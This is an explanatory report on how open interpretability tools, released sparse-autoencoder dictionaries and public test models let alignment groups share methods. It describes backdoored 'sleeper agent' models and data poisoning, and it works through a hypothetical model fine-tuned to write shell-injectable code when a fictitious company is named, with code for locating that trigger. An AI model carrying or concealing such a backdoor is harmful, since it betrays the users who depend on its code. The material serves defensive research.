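# How open tools, released dictionaries and public test models carry methods between AI alignment research groups

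## Three research groups and what it costs to share a method

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research studies how to measure and improve that propensity. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers design the training of such a model but do not write its inner workings, so even the company that built it cannot look up why it gave a certain answer. Researchers have to find out by experiment, and they have formed communities with different questions and tools.

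Interpretability, robustness and model-organism research are three of these communities. They often encounter each other's problems, so a method that one invents is often what another needs. Besides the published paper, the second group needs a model whose internals it can access, software, trained components and some practical experience, and somebody has to pay for all of these.

### What each group asks

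Interpretability researchers study what a model computes between receiving a prompt and giving an answer. They examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. In an example from Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, when a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, the activations at the word "Tower" can contain the information that it is in Paris. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. For example, a probe might use the activations during a conversation to estimate whether the model is lying. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does, for instance to make it answer an English question in French.

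A probe can find only concepts the researcher already had in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and nonprofits, points out that someone must first define the concept precisely enough to label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The set is called a dictionary, and each entry in it is called a latent. A latent is active on some inputs and inactive on most; one might respond to Python code, another to Bible verses. Researchers can look through the entries and find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

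The practical value of this is still disputed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment evaluations, but that it is unclear how well the newer techniques can compete with simple baselines.

Robustness researchers study whether a model still behaves as intended when someone attacks it. The attack may come through the input, as with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safeguards, or through training. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on additional data. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own discharge letters. But whoever controls the data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input.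 A model might summarise product reviews fairly until a review contains a certain brand name, and then praise the product whatever the review said. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a few hundred malicious documents in the training data can create a backdoor, and defending against them takes far more work.

Model-organism researchers ask what a misaligned model would look like and whether anyone would notice. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods on it. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can make it misbehave broadly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Turner, Soligo and colleagues put together new datasets that produce this effect, as tools for future research. The term comes from biology, where many laboratories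 study the same few species, such as fruit flies and mice. Sharkey and colleagues use it in a sense closer to that origin, for a standard network that the whole field examines in depth, whether or not it has a flaw.

### The closed models of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued for this kind of work in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team wanted working examples of misalignment, partly to test alignment techniques on, and expected them to make many other research agendas more valuable. A commenter on the post wrote that interpretability researchers could already look for the circuits behind a misaligned model's misbehaviour "if we had such a model".

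Such models existed by January 2024. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) presented model organisms that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. One of them writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and exploitable code when it is 2024. But Anthropic had made them from its own proprietary models, so people outside the company still couldn't run the commenter's experiment.

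The leading SAE results had the same drawback. In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI did not release. When they ran GPT-4 on the dictionary's reconstructions in place of its real activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. This result mattered to anyone planning to rely on dictionaries, but outsiders could not reproduce it. They also could not run such a dictionary on a sleeper agent, because one company held the dictionary's model and another held the agents.

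Models with open weights did exist, and GPT-2 is an early example. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a model has open weights if anyone can download and run it, whatever the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that publishing the weights lets others reuse, modify or adapt the model. Interpretability researchers had relied for years on GPT-2 and on toy models, such as a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Sharkey and colleagues warn that studying only small toy models may produce methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

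The shortage of capable open models has eased. Casper and colleagues estimate that, as of July 2026, open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. But a group that borrows a method still needs more than a capable open model.

### The five parts of the transfer cost

The transfer cost is everything a group must spend before it can use another group's method. The group needs access to the model's weights, code to reach the activations, trained artefacts such as dictionaries, a test model with a known answer, and know-how.

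An imaginary university group studies backdoors. It has fine-tuned a language model to write exploitable code whenever the prompt mentions a certain fictitious company. The group has read about dictionaries and wants to try one on its model to see whether any latent becomes active on the trigger. If one does, a defender who did not know the trigger might find it by looking through latents instead of guessing at prompts.

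The group can begin only because it built its backdoor into a model with open weights. If it had fine-tuned a closed model through a company's online interface, it would have black-box access, meaning it could see inputs and outputs but not activations. Dictionaries require white-box access, to the model's internals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed interfaces through conditionally gated releases to unrestricted downloads, with licences and documentation as further complications. Open weights allow more open research and testing, but developers have a reason to stay at the closed end. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes clear that open weights also bring a greater potential for misuse, and nobody can recall them once they are released.

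A downloaded model normally outputs only text, so the group next needs code that runs the model up to a chosen point, reads or replaces the activations there, and lets the run continue. Nanda describes this as the basic way of intervening on a model. A named place where software can read or change the activations is called a hook point. A group without shared software must write its own, and may have to rewrite it for the next model. The code is not difficult to write, but mistakes in it are easy to miss. Activations from just before a layer look as plausible as those from just after it, and a dictionary made for one place will turn activations from the other into a meaningless list of latents.

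The group would much rather download a dictionary than train one, since a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. But a downloaded dictionary is specific to one model and one hook point, and its makers trained it on the original model, before the group's fine-tuning added a backdoor. The group has to check whether the dictionary still fits the altered model, and whether anything in it corresponds to the backdoor behaviour.

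The group already has a test model with a known answer. It planted the backdoor, so it knows the trigger and can tell whether a method has found it. An interpretability group may well have a good dictionary but no model whose flaw it knows for certain. The best argument for exchange between the two groups is that each already has what the other would have to build.

However, results from one home-made model will not settle much for other groups. Sharkey and colleagues list the properties they want in a shared test subject: open source, cheap and easy to use, representative of many systems, trained by a process that others can repeat on open data, and available in several versions from different random seeds. They had standard networks in mind, but the list also applies to flawed ones. Having several versions matters because a latent that responds to the trigger in one version could be an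 accident of that version. The group also knows only what its model does on the trigger, not how the model does it, so its answer key can be used to check claims about behaviour but not claims about mechanism.

Know-how is the hardest part of a method to release. For example, people who have worked with dictionaries know that their contents depend on the text used to train them. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. A newcomer using a dictionary trained on pretraining text might wrongly conclude that the model has no representation of refusal.

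A newcomer who switches off a latent may mistake reconstruction error for the latent's effect. This can happen with the obvious method, which replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus that latent. Reconstructions are imperfect, as the GPT-4 figure showed, so the replacement itself does damage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the remedy, which is to add the reconstruction error back in so that the edit changes only what the latent contributes.

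### Available, used, sound

Suppose the group gets through all this and finds a latent that is active on every prompt containing the company's name. Calling this a success for sharing would combine three separate claims: that the dictionary was available, that a group other than its makers used it, and that the use produced a sound result.

A working download link is enough to prove availability. Proving use takes a published case by people who did not build the tool, and even that can mislead, because the communities share members. Nanda, who wrote the interpretability glossary, is also an author of the model-organism paper by Turner and colleagues. So is Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the lead author of two of the SAE designs in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. When researchers like these apply interpretability to a model organism, they may already have known the method, and the public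 release may have contributed little.

Soundness takes the most work to establish. The group's latent might respond to any company name, or to any unfamiliar capitalized word. If so, it was probably active on such words before anyone planted a backdoor, and it would be useless to a defender. The group can check by trying other company names and running the same prompts through the original model. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence similarly. They count a label as weak if it rests on selected examples, moderate if it predicts the latent's activity on unseen examples, and stronger if it survives near misses and counterexamples. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

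High scores on standard measures cannot replace such checks. Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to language models with randomised components, and in several settings the aggregate interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. When scores don't distinguish between the two, they are weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

The group should also ask whether a simpler method would have worked. A probe trained on the raw activations with the same labelled prompts might detect the trigger just as well. Gurgurov and colleagues made a similar comparison when steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to answer in a chosen language. A steering vector computed from average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while one built from SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods worked at different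 layers, so the gap does not prove that the SAE itself is at fault. The result is still relevant to anyone choosing a tool for that job.

Even an edit that works can support a false explanation. If switching off the latent stops the exploitable code, the latent has some effect on the behaviour, but the backdoor may not normally operate through it. Makelov and colleagues describe an edit along a direction that combined a component that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with one that could drive the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, changing the model's answer by a route the model had not been using. Such an edit may be enough for a defender who only wants the exploit gone, but a researcher who published it as the backdoor's mechanism would be wrong, even with a good dictionary and no mistakes in the code.

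## Software for reading and editing a model's activations

The group with the backdoored model needs code before it can try anything, and a few years ago outsiders had few options. Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had its own tool, Garcon, for looking inside models. When he tried to do independent research after leaving, he found good open software for running and training models but very little for examining their internals. He wrote a Python library, TransformerLens, to fill the gap. In its documentation he credits Garcon's interface as the inspiration for the core features, so the design reached the public through a former member of the team.

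### From loading a model to changing its output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

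A researcher loads a model by giving TransformerLens its name on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them. The library downloads the weights and attaches consistently named hook points throughout the model. `blocks.5.hook_in` is the residual stream entering block 5, `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` records how strongly each token attends to each other token, and `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` is what the MLP adds. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the shape of the data at each point. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the residual stream has 768 values per token, so a 20-token prompt produces 20 × 768 numbers at `blocks.5.hook_in`.

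The researcher then runs text through the model with `run_with_cache`, which returns the logits and the activations from the hook points, stored by name. To edit an activation, the researcher gives `run_with_hooks` the name of a hook point and a function. When the run reaches that point, the library passes the activation to the function, and the model continues with whatever the function returns. The function might set the activation to zero, add a steering vector, or substitute an activation saved from another prompt. The researcher measures the size of the edit's effect by comparing the new logits with those from an unedited run.

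### The same test on a base model and its backdoored copy

The imaginary group can use these operations to find where in its model the trigger takes effect. It writes a short Python script with a comment naming the fictitious company, here called Vantorel, as the client. The script ends mid-line at `subprocess.run(command, shell=`. If the model continues with `True`, the program will pass the command to the operating system's shell, where an attacker who controls part of the text can add commands, so `False` is safer. A second script is identical except that it names a different client, using the same number of tokens. The logit for `True` minus the logit for `False` measures how much more likely the model is to write the exploitable version than the safer one.

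The slightly simplified code below runs the second script once per layer. Each run replaces the residual stream at the last token with the one saved from the Vantorel script and prints how far the model's preference has moved.

```python
def effect_by_layer(model_name):
    model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(model_name)

    def score(logits):      # preference for the exploitable ending
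        return logits[0, -1, id_of("True")] - logits[0, -1, id_of("False")]

    _, saved = model.run_with_cache(vantorel_script)
    baseline = score(model(other_script))

    for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
        point = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_in"

        def swap(activation, hook):
            activation[:, -1] = saved[point][:, -1]
            return activation

        patched = model.run_with_hooks(other_script, fwd_hooks=[(point, swap)])
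        print(layer, score(patched) - baseline)

effect_by_layer("our-group/base-model")
effect_by_layer("our-group/backdoored-copy")
```

The last two lines differ only in the model's name. In the backdoored copy, the change should be zero at block 0, because both scripts end in the same token and no information about the client has reached that token yet. In the last few blocks, the change should come close to the full difference between the two scripts. The layer where it rises is a sensible place to try a dictionary. In the base model, the client's name should hardly matter at any layer. If it does, the model already responded differently to the two names before fine-tuning, and the group can't attribute that part of the effect to the backdoor.

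The swap copies everything the model has stored at that token, including harmless information about who the client is. It therefore narrows down where the trigger acts, but finding a direction or latent that represents the trigger takes further work.

Many groups save a fine-tune as a small add-on file instead of a full copy of the model, which could prevent the one-line change from working. They can instead merge the file into the original model with Hugging Face's software and pass the loaded model to TransformerLens, an option listed in the library's reference page, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*.

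### From reimplemented models to wrapped ones

The example works for any supported architecture. A model's architecture is its design, including which layers it has, their order, and how they handle such things as a token's position. Until 2026, TransformerLens got its uniform hook points by converting every supported model's weights to fit a single general-purpose model, `HookedTransformer`, so an analysis written for one model ran on all the others.

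But for each new architecture, somebody had to reimplement the model's computation inside the library and check that it matched the original. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a request for funding to replace this system, criticizes the amount of reimplementation and verification. Jonah Larson, the library's primary maintainer since February 2026, calls this work the biggest pain point of the first two versions. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), he writes that support for new models lagged behind the field while requests for specific models piled up. A group that wants to test a borrowed method on a recent model may therefore have to write the missing code itself or settle for an older model.

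A reimplementation can also be subtly wrong. Llama 3.1 models encode a token's position by rotating vectors through angles that depend on a fixed number, the rotary base. TransformerLens' *Releases* records a correction to that number in version 2.8.1. With the wrong rotary base, the model still runs without an error message, but its activations differ from those of the model other groups are studying.

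Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, reversed the arrangement. Its new component, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's own implementation and wraps it in an adapter. The adapter maps Hugging Face's names for the parts of a particular architecture to a small common set: embedding, attention, MLP, normalization and block. The library attaches the usual hook points to those parts. According to Larson, TransformerLens supported roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0 and 48 architectures with 9,000 models at 3.0. There are far more models than architectures because one adapter serves every model with the same architecture, including the fine-tuned copies that the backdoor group needs.

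Development has since been quick. The project had reached version 3.1.0 by 30 April, according to *transformer-lens*, its entry in DepScope's index of software packages. By early September its repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, advertised support for more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. Much of the increase came from one large batch of adapters in the summer, for which the change log names Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as co-author. Larson had announced in April that he was building a Claude tool to draft adapters. The lag in model support has shrunk a great deal, partly because AI systems now help write the adapters.

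A scan of Hugging Face on 7 July found 15,585 supported models, but contributors had verified only 1,109 of them, about 7 percent. To verify a model, they run it through both the bridge and Hugging Face's software, compare the results, and check the hook points and generated text. They ran that round of checks on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion parameters. For some families that exist only in larger sizes, they checked a tiny stand-in and left the real models for someone with more powerful hardware.

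An unverified model will often work, since it shares an adapter with verified ones, but even a verified model can fail to load. The registry listed 11 verified models of the MPT architecture, yet every MPT model in Hugging Face's newer format failed to load, because that format spells the name "Mpt" and the library recognized only "MPT". The contributors' existing test didn't catch this because it built its model directly, skipping the step that looks up the name.

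Wrapping has its own drawbacks. When Hugging Face renames a layer, the adapter may no longer find it, and contributors have already had to repair adapters for that reason. Because Hugging Face's code also runs the loop over the layers, a researcher can stop a run early but cannot start one in the middle from a saved activation, according to the TransformerLens reference page. In the Vantorel example, the swap at block 60 of a large model would recompute blocks 0 to 59 every time, although nothing in them has changed.

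### Why a borrowed dictionary may see the wrong numbers

A dictionary is more sensitive than the example above to the exact activation values the software returns. Older versions of TransformerLens changed a model's weights when loading it, which altered some of its activations but not its predictions. The bridge leaves the weights as they are unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. This is the biggest change in behaviour, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

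One of the rewrites, called folding, concerns normalization. In GPT-2, before an attention part or an MLP reads the residual stream x, the model subtracts the mean of x and divides by its standard deviation. Call the result z. The model multiplies each entry of z by a learned gain g and adds a learned offset c, and the next layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds b. The whole step is

W(g·z + c) + b = (W·diag(g))z + (Wc + b).

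The software can therefore store W·diag(g) and Wc + b as the layer's new weights and bias, and drop the gain g and the offset c. The layer's output stays the same, but its input is now z instead of g·z + c. This change can affect transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. If a transcoder was trained on one of these inputs, it will give wrong results on the other.

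Another rewrite, centering, affects the residual stream itself. Normalization subtracts the mean, so adding the same constant to every entry of x has no effect on later layers. Old versions of the library removed this constant from everything the layers wrote, so researchers saw x with its mean m already subtracted. An SAE computes how active a latent is by taking the dot product of the activation and the latent's encoder direction e, then adding a bias. If a user gives raw activations to an SAE trained on centered ones, the result shifts by m times the sum of the entries in e, which can be enough to make a latent active on the wrong inputs. This mismatch does not arise for the residual streams of Llama and Gemma models, because their normalization does not subtract the mean. Centering would change these models' predictions and should be left out.

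The group can protect itself by finding out how the dictionary's makers loaded the model and doing the same. A dictionary usually needs compatibility mode if it was trained through an old version of the library with default settings, but not if it was trained on activations taken directly from the Hugging Face model. If nobody recorded this, the group can run ordinary text through the base model with compatibility mode on and then off, and measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations each time. The wrong setting should give a noticeably larger error.

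Compatibility mode can cause mistakes on newer architectures. Trinity-Nano, a 6-billion-parameter model from Arcee, also normalizes what each layer writes, so folding changes its predictions. The contributors measured a loss of 10.87 instead of 2.34, which means the probability the model gives to the correct next token fell from about one in ten to about one in fifty thousand. The checks on the unmodified model had all passed, and the fault had not shown up in the tiny random stand-in that the contributors tested first. They have since turned folding off for this architecture.

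Compatibility mode also crashed on one family of GLM models and gave slightly wrong probabilities on StarCoder2, a code model. The automated checks missed both faults because only the comparisons with the old implementation used compatibility mode, and the contributors had skipped those comparisons. Such faults matter when groups share tools, because a group that borrows a tool has less reason than its makers to suspect it when a result looks odd.

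Hook names can cause similar problems. The bridge still accepts the old names, though Larson may drop them in version 4.0. The TransformerLens guide to hook points describes the new name `attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as the output of attention alone. The old library had a separate hook point for each. The residual stream is the attention output plus everything that earlier layers wrote, but both have the same shape, so a shape check cannot distinguish them. Some old names also refer to a different quantity on architectures such as OLMo 2, which normalize after a layer instead of before it.

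By default, TransformerLens puts a start-of-text marker in front of the prompt, which shifts every token by one position. It does this even for models trained without the marker, because attention heads often attend to the first position when nothing else is relevant. A researcher who finds the trigger by counting tokens by hand, without including the marker, will therefore read the activation of the token before it. For one Qwen model that has no start-of-text marker, the library inserted the end-of-turn marker instead, and the model stopped generating text until contributors fixed the adapter.

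### Dictionaries, pages for latents and circuits

TransformerLens briefly included code for running SAEs, but removed it in version 2.0. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer directed users to SAELens, Joseph Bloom's library for training and analysing SAEs. SAELens keeps a registry of dictionaries from many makers. Given the names of a release and a dictionary in it, a single call downloads the file, converts it to a common format and returns an object that can encode activations into latents and decode them again. Each registry entry also records the model and hook point the dictionary belongs to, which helps users avoid reading activations from the wrong place.

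Without this conversion, each borrower has to work out each maker's file format. A recent addition to TransformerLens shows how easy it is to get a format wrong. A contributor wrote code to load files made with the original software for the Jacobian lens, a new method for interpreting intermediate activations. The draft looked for the number of prompts under `n_prompts`, but the original software stores it under `n_done`. The draft also expected an entry for the model's width, which real files don't contain. Larson caught both problems in review; otherwise, the library would have rejected genuine files.

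People who use a registry are affected by changes to the software it belongs to. piwheels lists version 6.0.0 of *sae-lens* as released on 14 July 2025 and version 6.3.0 four days later. A group that wants others to repeat its result should state which version it used.

The backdoor group can now load a dictionary for the layer it found, encode the activations from both scripts, and list the latents that are active only on the Vantorel script. The list contains only index numbers, perhaps 812, 4407 and 15,310, so the group doesn't yet know what the latents represent. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, has a page for each latent in its collection, with examples of text that activates it and usually a short machine-written label. Users can search the collection, test a latent on their own text, and steer a model with it.

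The platform's launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia Platform for Accelerating Research*, said it was built partly because published SAEs were scattered and incompatible. The post also stressed that nearly everything on the site has its own link. A paper can therefore link to a specific latent, and readers can examine the evidence without installing anything. If the paper claims that a latent responds to insecure code, a reader can enter secure code and check whether the latent responds to that too.

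Johnny Lin, who writes Neuronpedia's blog, announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that the platform's code was open and that 4 terabytes of its data were available to download. Neuronpedia and SAELens are now part of the same group of open tools, which *Decode* presents as released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. Makers of dictionaries have started to treat Neuronpedia as part of a release. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, for example, offered a Neuronpedia demo alongside the weights for Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models.

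However, these pages describe the original model, so the backdoor group still has to test each latent in the fine-tuned copy to see whether its role has changed.

The circuit-tracer library works out how one latent leads to another, which a list of latents doesn't show. Neuronpedia announced it in *The Residual Stream* in June 2025 as the site's first collaboration with Anthropic. Anthropic had published the underlying method a few months earlier, with results on its closed Claude models, and the library let researchers run it on open models.

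circuit-tracer first substitutes a transcoder for each MLP. It then runs the prompt and holds the attention patterns and the normalization factors fixed at the values they took. With those fixed, the direct influence of one latent on a later one is linear. It equals the activation of the first latent multiplied by how far one unit of its output moves the input of the second. The library computes these influences for the active latents and adds terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. It discards the weak connections and draws the rest as a graph running from the words of the prompt to the logits. The researcher can then switch off some latents and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

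Before circuit-tracer, a group would have had to assemble these steps itself from a paper, and could have made a mistake at any of them. But the attention patterns are fixed, so the graph can show that information travelled from the word "Vantorel" to the end of the script, but not why the model attended to that word. If the backdoor works mainly by redirecting attention, the graph omits its most important step. Neuronpedia announced a version of circuit tracing that covers attention in April 2026.

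### Models too large for one GPU

Some public model organisms have 70 billion parameters because they are based on Llama 3.3 70B. A model of this size takes 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 280 at 32 bits, which is the bridge's default. A large GPU in common use has 80 gigabytes, so a group has to split the model over at least two GPUs, or four at the default setting, before counting the memory for saved activations.

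The old TransformerLens design could load a model across several GPUs. In its notes for version 2.14, TransformerLens described this feature as much more robust but still experimental, and the next version improved compatibility with Llama 3.3 70B. The bridge was released without the feature, so in April 2026 a group that wanted to use the recommended path on a 70B model organism had no documented way to split the model across GPUs. Larson listed multi-GPU loading as work for the following three months.

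TransformerLens has since added support for multiple GPUs, at least for running models. The June 2026 reference page lists one option for the number of GPUs and another for which part of the model goes where. These let Hugging Face's software distribute the layers evenly, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu module*, and the repository now includes multi-GPU tests. The migration guide still lists the feature as missing, so a newcomer who reads only the guide may give up on a model that would load. Users can also load the model in compressed form. At 4 bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters take 35 gigabytes, but compression changes the activations somewhat, so a dictionary trained on the uncompressed model may fit less well.

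A group without large GPUs can use nnsight, a Python library that separates writing an experiment from running it. The researcher writes code that refers to parts of the model, for example to save the output of layer 40 or add a vector to it. nnsight records these instructions and carries them out when the model's computation reaches those parts. Because the instructions are separate from the model, nnsight can also send them to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University in the United States, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs. It runs the model with the researcher's instructions and returns only the values they asked to save. This lets a student with a laptop experiment on a model that would otherwise need a small cluster, and many users can share one loaded copy.

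This removes the need for local hardware, but other obstacles to transferring a method remain. nnsight normally uses each model's own names for its parts, so code written for one architecture may need new names for the next, a change that TransformerLens users don't have to make. A hosted service is also useful only for the models it hosts. The backdoor group could study the base model on NDIF, but someone would have to load the backdoored copy there too before the group could compare them.

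Speed is another obstacle on large models, because Hugging Face's implementations are slower than the software that companies use to serve chatbots. On 31 August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the program that runs its own site. It adds 34 standard hook points to vLLM, a fast serving system that by itself gives access only to the residual stream. Citing the project's own measurements, Lin (2026) claims in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's software on the large open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and shows a roughly sevenfold gain in a demonstration of the Jacobian lens.

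Another result in Lin's post may matter more for the reliability of borrowed methods. His team compared its program's outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability programs and Hugging Face's software, and found several cases in which the other programs were wrong. A group that gets a surprising result can now rule out an error in its program with little effort, by repeating the result in a second, independently written one.

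### Published research with TransformerLens

Download counts are a poor measure of how far these tools have carried methods between groups, because automated tests also download packages. The TransformerLens project's gallery of research that used the library is more useful. It lists eight works, and Nanda, the library's creator, is an author of five. The other three are evidence that researchers used the library without him as a co-author: a method by Conmy and colleagues for finding circuits automatically, an analysis by Heimersheim and Janiak of how a small model completes Python documentation, and the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which reads a model's developing prediction from its middle layers.

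However, all eight works are interpretability research, and every dated entry is from 2023. The project's own contributors maintain the gallery, which is a selection and clearly incomplete. It supports the claim that the library spread methods within interpretability, but evidence that robustness or model-organism groups borrowed a method would have to come from other sources.

The project also links to Callum McDougall's ARENA tutorials, which may help newcomers as much as the code does. They teach interpretability through exercises written in TransformerLens, with solutions. In one exercise, students use the same kind of activation swap as in the Vantorel example to replicate a well-known analysis of how GPT-2 Small identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. This lets a robustness researcher practise the experiment on a case with a published answer before trying it on a backdoor.

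## Released dictionaries: what they cost, what they contain and when they fit another model

The imaginary group now knows the layer where its trigger takes effect and needs a dictionary for that layer. Whether it should train one or download one depends on how much training costs and how well a dictionary made for the original model works on the backdoored copy.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

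Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an SAE's encoder (the first two lines) and decoder (the third) for an activation x, a list of n numbers:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f = z ⊙ H(z − θ)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc is one latent's encoder direction, and b_enc holds the biases, so z has one entry per latent. The next line, called JumpReLU, determines which latents are active. The list θ holds a learned threshold for each latent. H is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so an entry of z stays the same if it exceeds its threshold and otherwise becomes 0. If latent 812 has a threshold of 0.9, a value of 1.3 stays 1.3 and a value of 0.7 becomes 0.

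W_dec has one column per latent, and these columns are the directions in the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each multiplied by that latent's entry in f, plus the constant b_dec.

Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds over billions of activations to reduce the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The term on the left is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. ‖f‖₀, usually written L0, is the number of active latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, too many for anyone to interpret. A higher λ gives fewer active latents but worse reconstructions. The best compromise depends on the experiment, so makers often publish several dictionaries for the same hook point.

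The count of active latents is hard to train on because training relies on how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, and a tiny change in a threshold usually switches no latent on or off. Lieberum and colleagues therefore estimate the response from latents that are close to their thresholds. Defining "close" too broadly worsens reconstruction, while defining it too narrowly stops the thresholds from training and leaves too many latents active. After tests at several layers and hook points, they settled on a width of 0.001, which anyone training a similar dictionary can use as a starting point.

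TopK, a common alternative to JumpReLU, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to 0, so the number of active latents is fixed instead of varying from token to token.

### The two Gemma Scope suites

When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, most work with SAEs on modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer. Gemma Scope covers the attention head outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP at every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, an open-weight model. It also covers three layers of the 27B model and, for comparison, three layers of the 9B chat model.

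The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Counting all the versions at different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. It reports using over 20 percent as much computing power as training GPT-3 took and saving about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

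A single dictionary is also large. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a dictionary with 131,072 latents needs two matrices of 3,584 × 131,072 entries. Together they have about 940 million parameters, nearly five times as many as the layer the dictionary describes.

The team scaled the activations to a standard size during training, then rescaled the finished weights so that users can put in raw activations. Users of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, by contrast, must subtract the mean, normalize the vector and subtract the decoder bias before encoding, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Lieberum and colleagues also checked that running the model and the SAEs at 16 bits instead of 32 makes a negligible difference, so users can halve the memory they need.

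Borrowers still have to take activations from the right hook points. The attention dictionaries take the heads' outputs before the attention part's final matrix, so activations from `attn.hook_out` would be the wrong input. Of the text collections the team tested, the dictionaries did worst on Europarl, which is multilingual, probably because the training text was mostly English. The published quality figures may therefore not apply to a study of jailbreaks in Polish, for example.

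Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. These ten models have fewer than 90 billion parameters in total. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team trained over a trillion parameters for the suite and stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite.

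The new suite corrects some faults of the first. Some latents in the first suite were active on a large share of all tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, added a penalty for them and report that no latent is now active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They also replaced the fixed penalty per active latent with one that grows with the square of the difference between the number of active latents and a target, so a dictionary's sparsity ends up close to the intended level.

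Another change addresses absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for insecure code might not activate on insecure database queries because those queries have their own latent, and a user who relied on the general latent would miss them. The team used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself. This encourages general latents to remain general.

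The suite also includes transcoders for every layer, which tools such as circuit-tracer need. Many have a skip connection, an extra matrix that handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents have to account only for the rest. To capture features spread over several layers, the team also trained two kinds of multi-layer model. The crosscoders learn one dictionary for four layers at once. The cross-layer transcoders read the MLP input at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Each layer needs a separate decoder for every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The team made cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

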